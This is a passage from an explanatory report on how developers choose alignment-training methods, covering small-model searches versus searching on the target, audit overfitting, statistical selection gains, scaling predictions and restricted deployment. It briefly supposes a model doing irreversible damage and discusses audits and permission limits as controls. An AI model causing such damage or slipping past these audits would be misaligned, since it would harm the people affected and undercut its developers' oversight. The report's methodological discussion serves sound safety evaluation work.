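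Wen and colleagues also describe the opposite risk, that a search on small models would discard ideas that might work on a more capable model. Ideas that used reinforcement learning or relied on examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models because those models weren't capable enough.

### Searching on the target itself

Chen and colleagues (August 2026) avoided this risk in one experiment by searching directly on a production-scale model. In that search, described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early Opus 4.8 checkpoint, and its best attempt scored 65% on an audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The search took about 60 hours and produced more than 50 data sets, the best of which had only about 2,400 examples.

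The comparison probably overstates how well the search worked, because the same Petri audit guided the search and scored its result. Sonnet 5 could keep whatever raised the audit score, and the winning attempt was the highest scorer among many noisy ones. If 50 equally good attempts each had a standard error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 4.5 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would last through the extensive reinforcement learning that often follows in production.

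Still, the experiment tested each attempt on the target, so it didn't depend on small models being a good guide. Its success isn't directly comparable with the failure on Sonnet 4 because the studies had different goals and measures. A fair test would take the best methods from a search on small models and the best from a search on the large model, then score both on the large model with an audit that neither search had used.

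### Choosing a method

A developer who can't search on the target should carry several methods forward from the small models. In Chen and colleagues' audits, methods in the middle of the leaderboard did about as well as the winners, so a developer loses little by including a few that didn't come first. Suppose several methods have the same predicted score on the target, but their true scores vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table shows the average gain from testing some of them precisely on the target and using the best.

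| Methods tested on the target | Average gain over picking one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points |

Most of the gain comes from the first few methods tested, and it is smaller when the methods are similar. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8, testing three gains only 1.9 points. One DPO variant, one steering method and one monitor are therefore a better selection than three DPO variants. It makes sense to include a method that did poorly on small models if there is good reason to think it needs a more capable model.

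The developer should compare these methods at several sizes, with the largest as close to the target as possible. If A's lead changes by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in size, and each comparison has a standard error of 2 points, tests at 1, 3 and 10 billion parameters predict the lead at 1,000 billion with a standard error of 7.2 points. Tests at 1, 10 and 100 billion reduce that error to 3.1 points. If the cost of a run is proportional to model size, the two smaller models add only 11% to the cost of the largest. The trend may still change with size, as it did in Li's mathematics results, where SimPO came last at three sizes and first at the fourth. For an outside researcher, the largest available model might be an analog released by the company, while the company can use its previous frontier model or an early checkpoint of the new one.

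Before each larger test, the developer should write down which method it expects to win, by how much and why. Chen and colleagues' agents had to describe their methods before seeing any scores, but they didn't have to predict how those methods would rank on a larger model. The prediction should include something the developer can measure before the test. For example, Wen and colleagues could have stated how strong Sonnet 4's preferences needed to be and checked them without training anything. Recording a prediction takes little effort, and a company that does it for every release will learn how often the methods that win its small tests also win the larger ones.

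Developers should give little weight to small advantages. With the earlier figures (a standard error of 2 points and a true advantage that varies by 5 points between settings), a lead in one setting has to exceed 9.4 points before the chance of a reversal falls below 10%. The threshold should be higher for a frontier model, because such a model lies outside the tested range. Among methods with smaller leads, the developer can choose by cost or by how well the model keeps its other abilities. The developer will then sometimes pass over a method that really was a few points better.

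Finally, the developer should test the remaining methods on the target, starting from the same checkpoint and using an audit that was not used to choose them. This takes far more compute than a test on a small model, but far less than a full search. In Chen and colleagues' search on a 32-billion-parameter model, 96 processors ran for a week and produced 340 scored attempts, or about 47 processor-hours per attempt. Their small models took half an hour each. Training the larger model three times with each of five finalists would have added only about 4% to the compute used in that search.

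The rarer failures are, the more test cases it takes to compare methods. A developer needs about 3,800 test cases per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 3% and 2%. For rates as low as those in OpenAI's simulation, 0.135% and 0.063%, the number is about 30,000. A large company can simulate past work on that scale, but most outside researchers probably cannot.

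Even a large test on the target can't cover the situations Yudkowsky and Soares worry about, in which the model could do irreversible damage. Here the developer can use another option from Zivich and colleagues, which is to narrow the target. A company that has tested a model only with limited permissions can at first deploy it only with those permissions. OpenAI initially restricted GPT-6 Astra's internal use before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. Limiting deployment in this way delays some of the model's benefits but keeps the conditions of use closer to those of the tests.

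Testing methods on the frontier model itself is practical only when a company can apply them late in training. If a method changes the pretraining data, each candidate would need its own frontier-scale training run. The company will have to choose among such methods using results from smaller models, and should be wary of a method whose large lead shrinks with each increase in model size.
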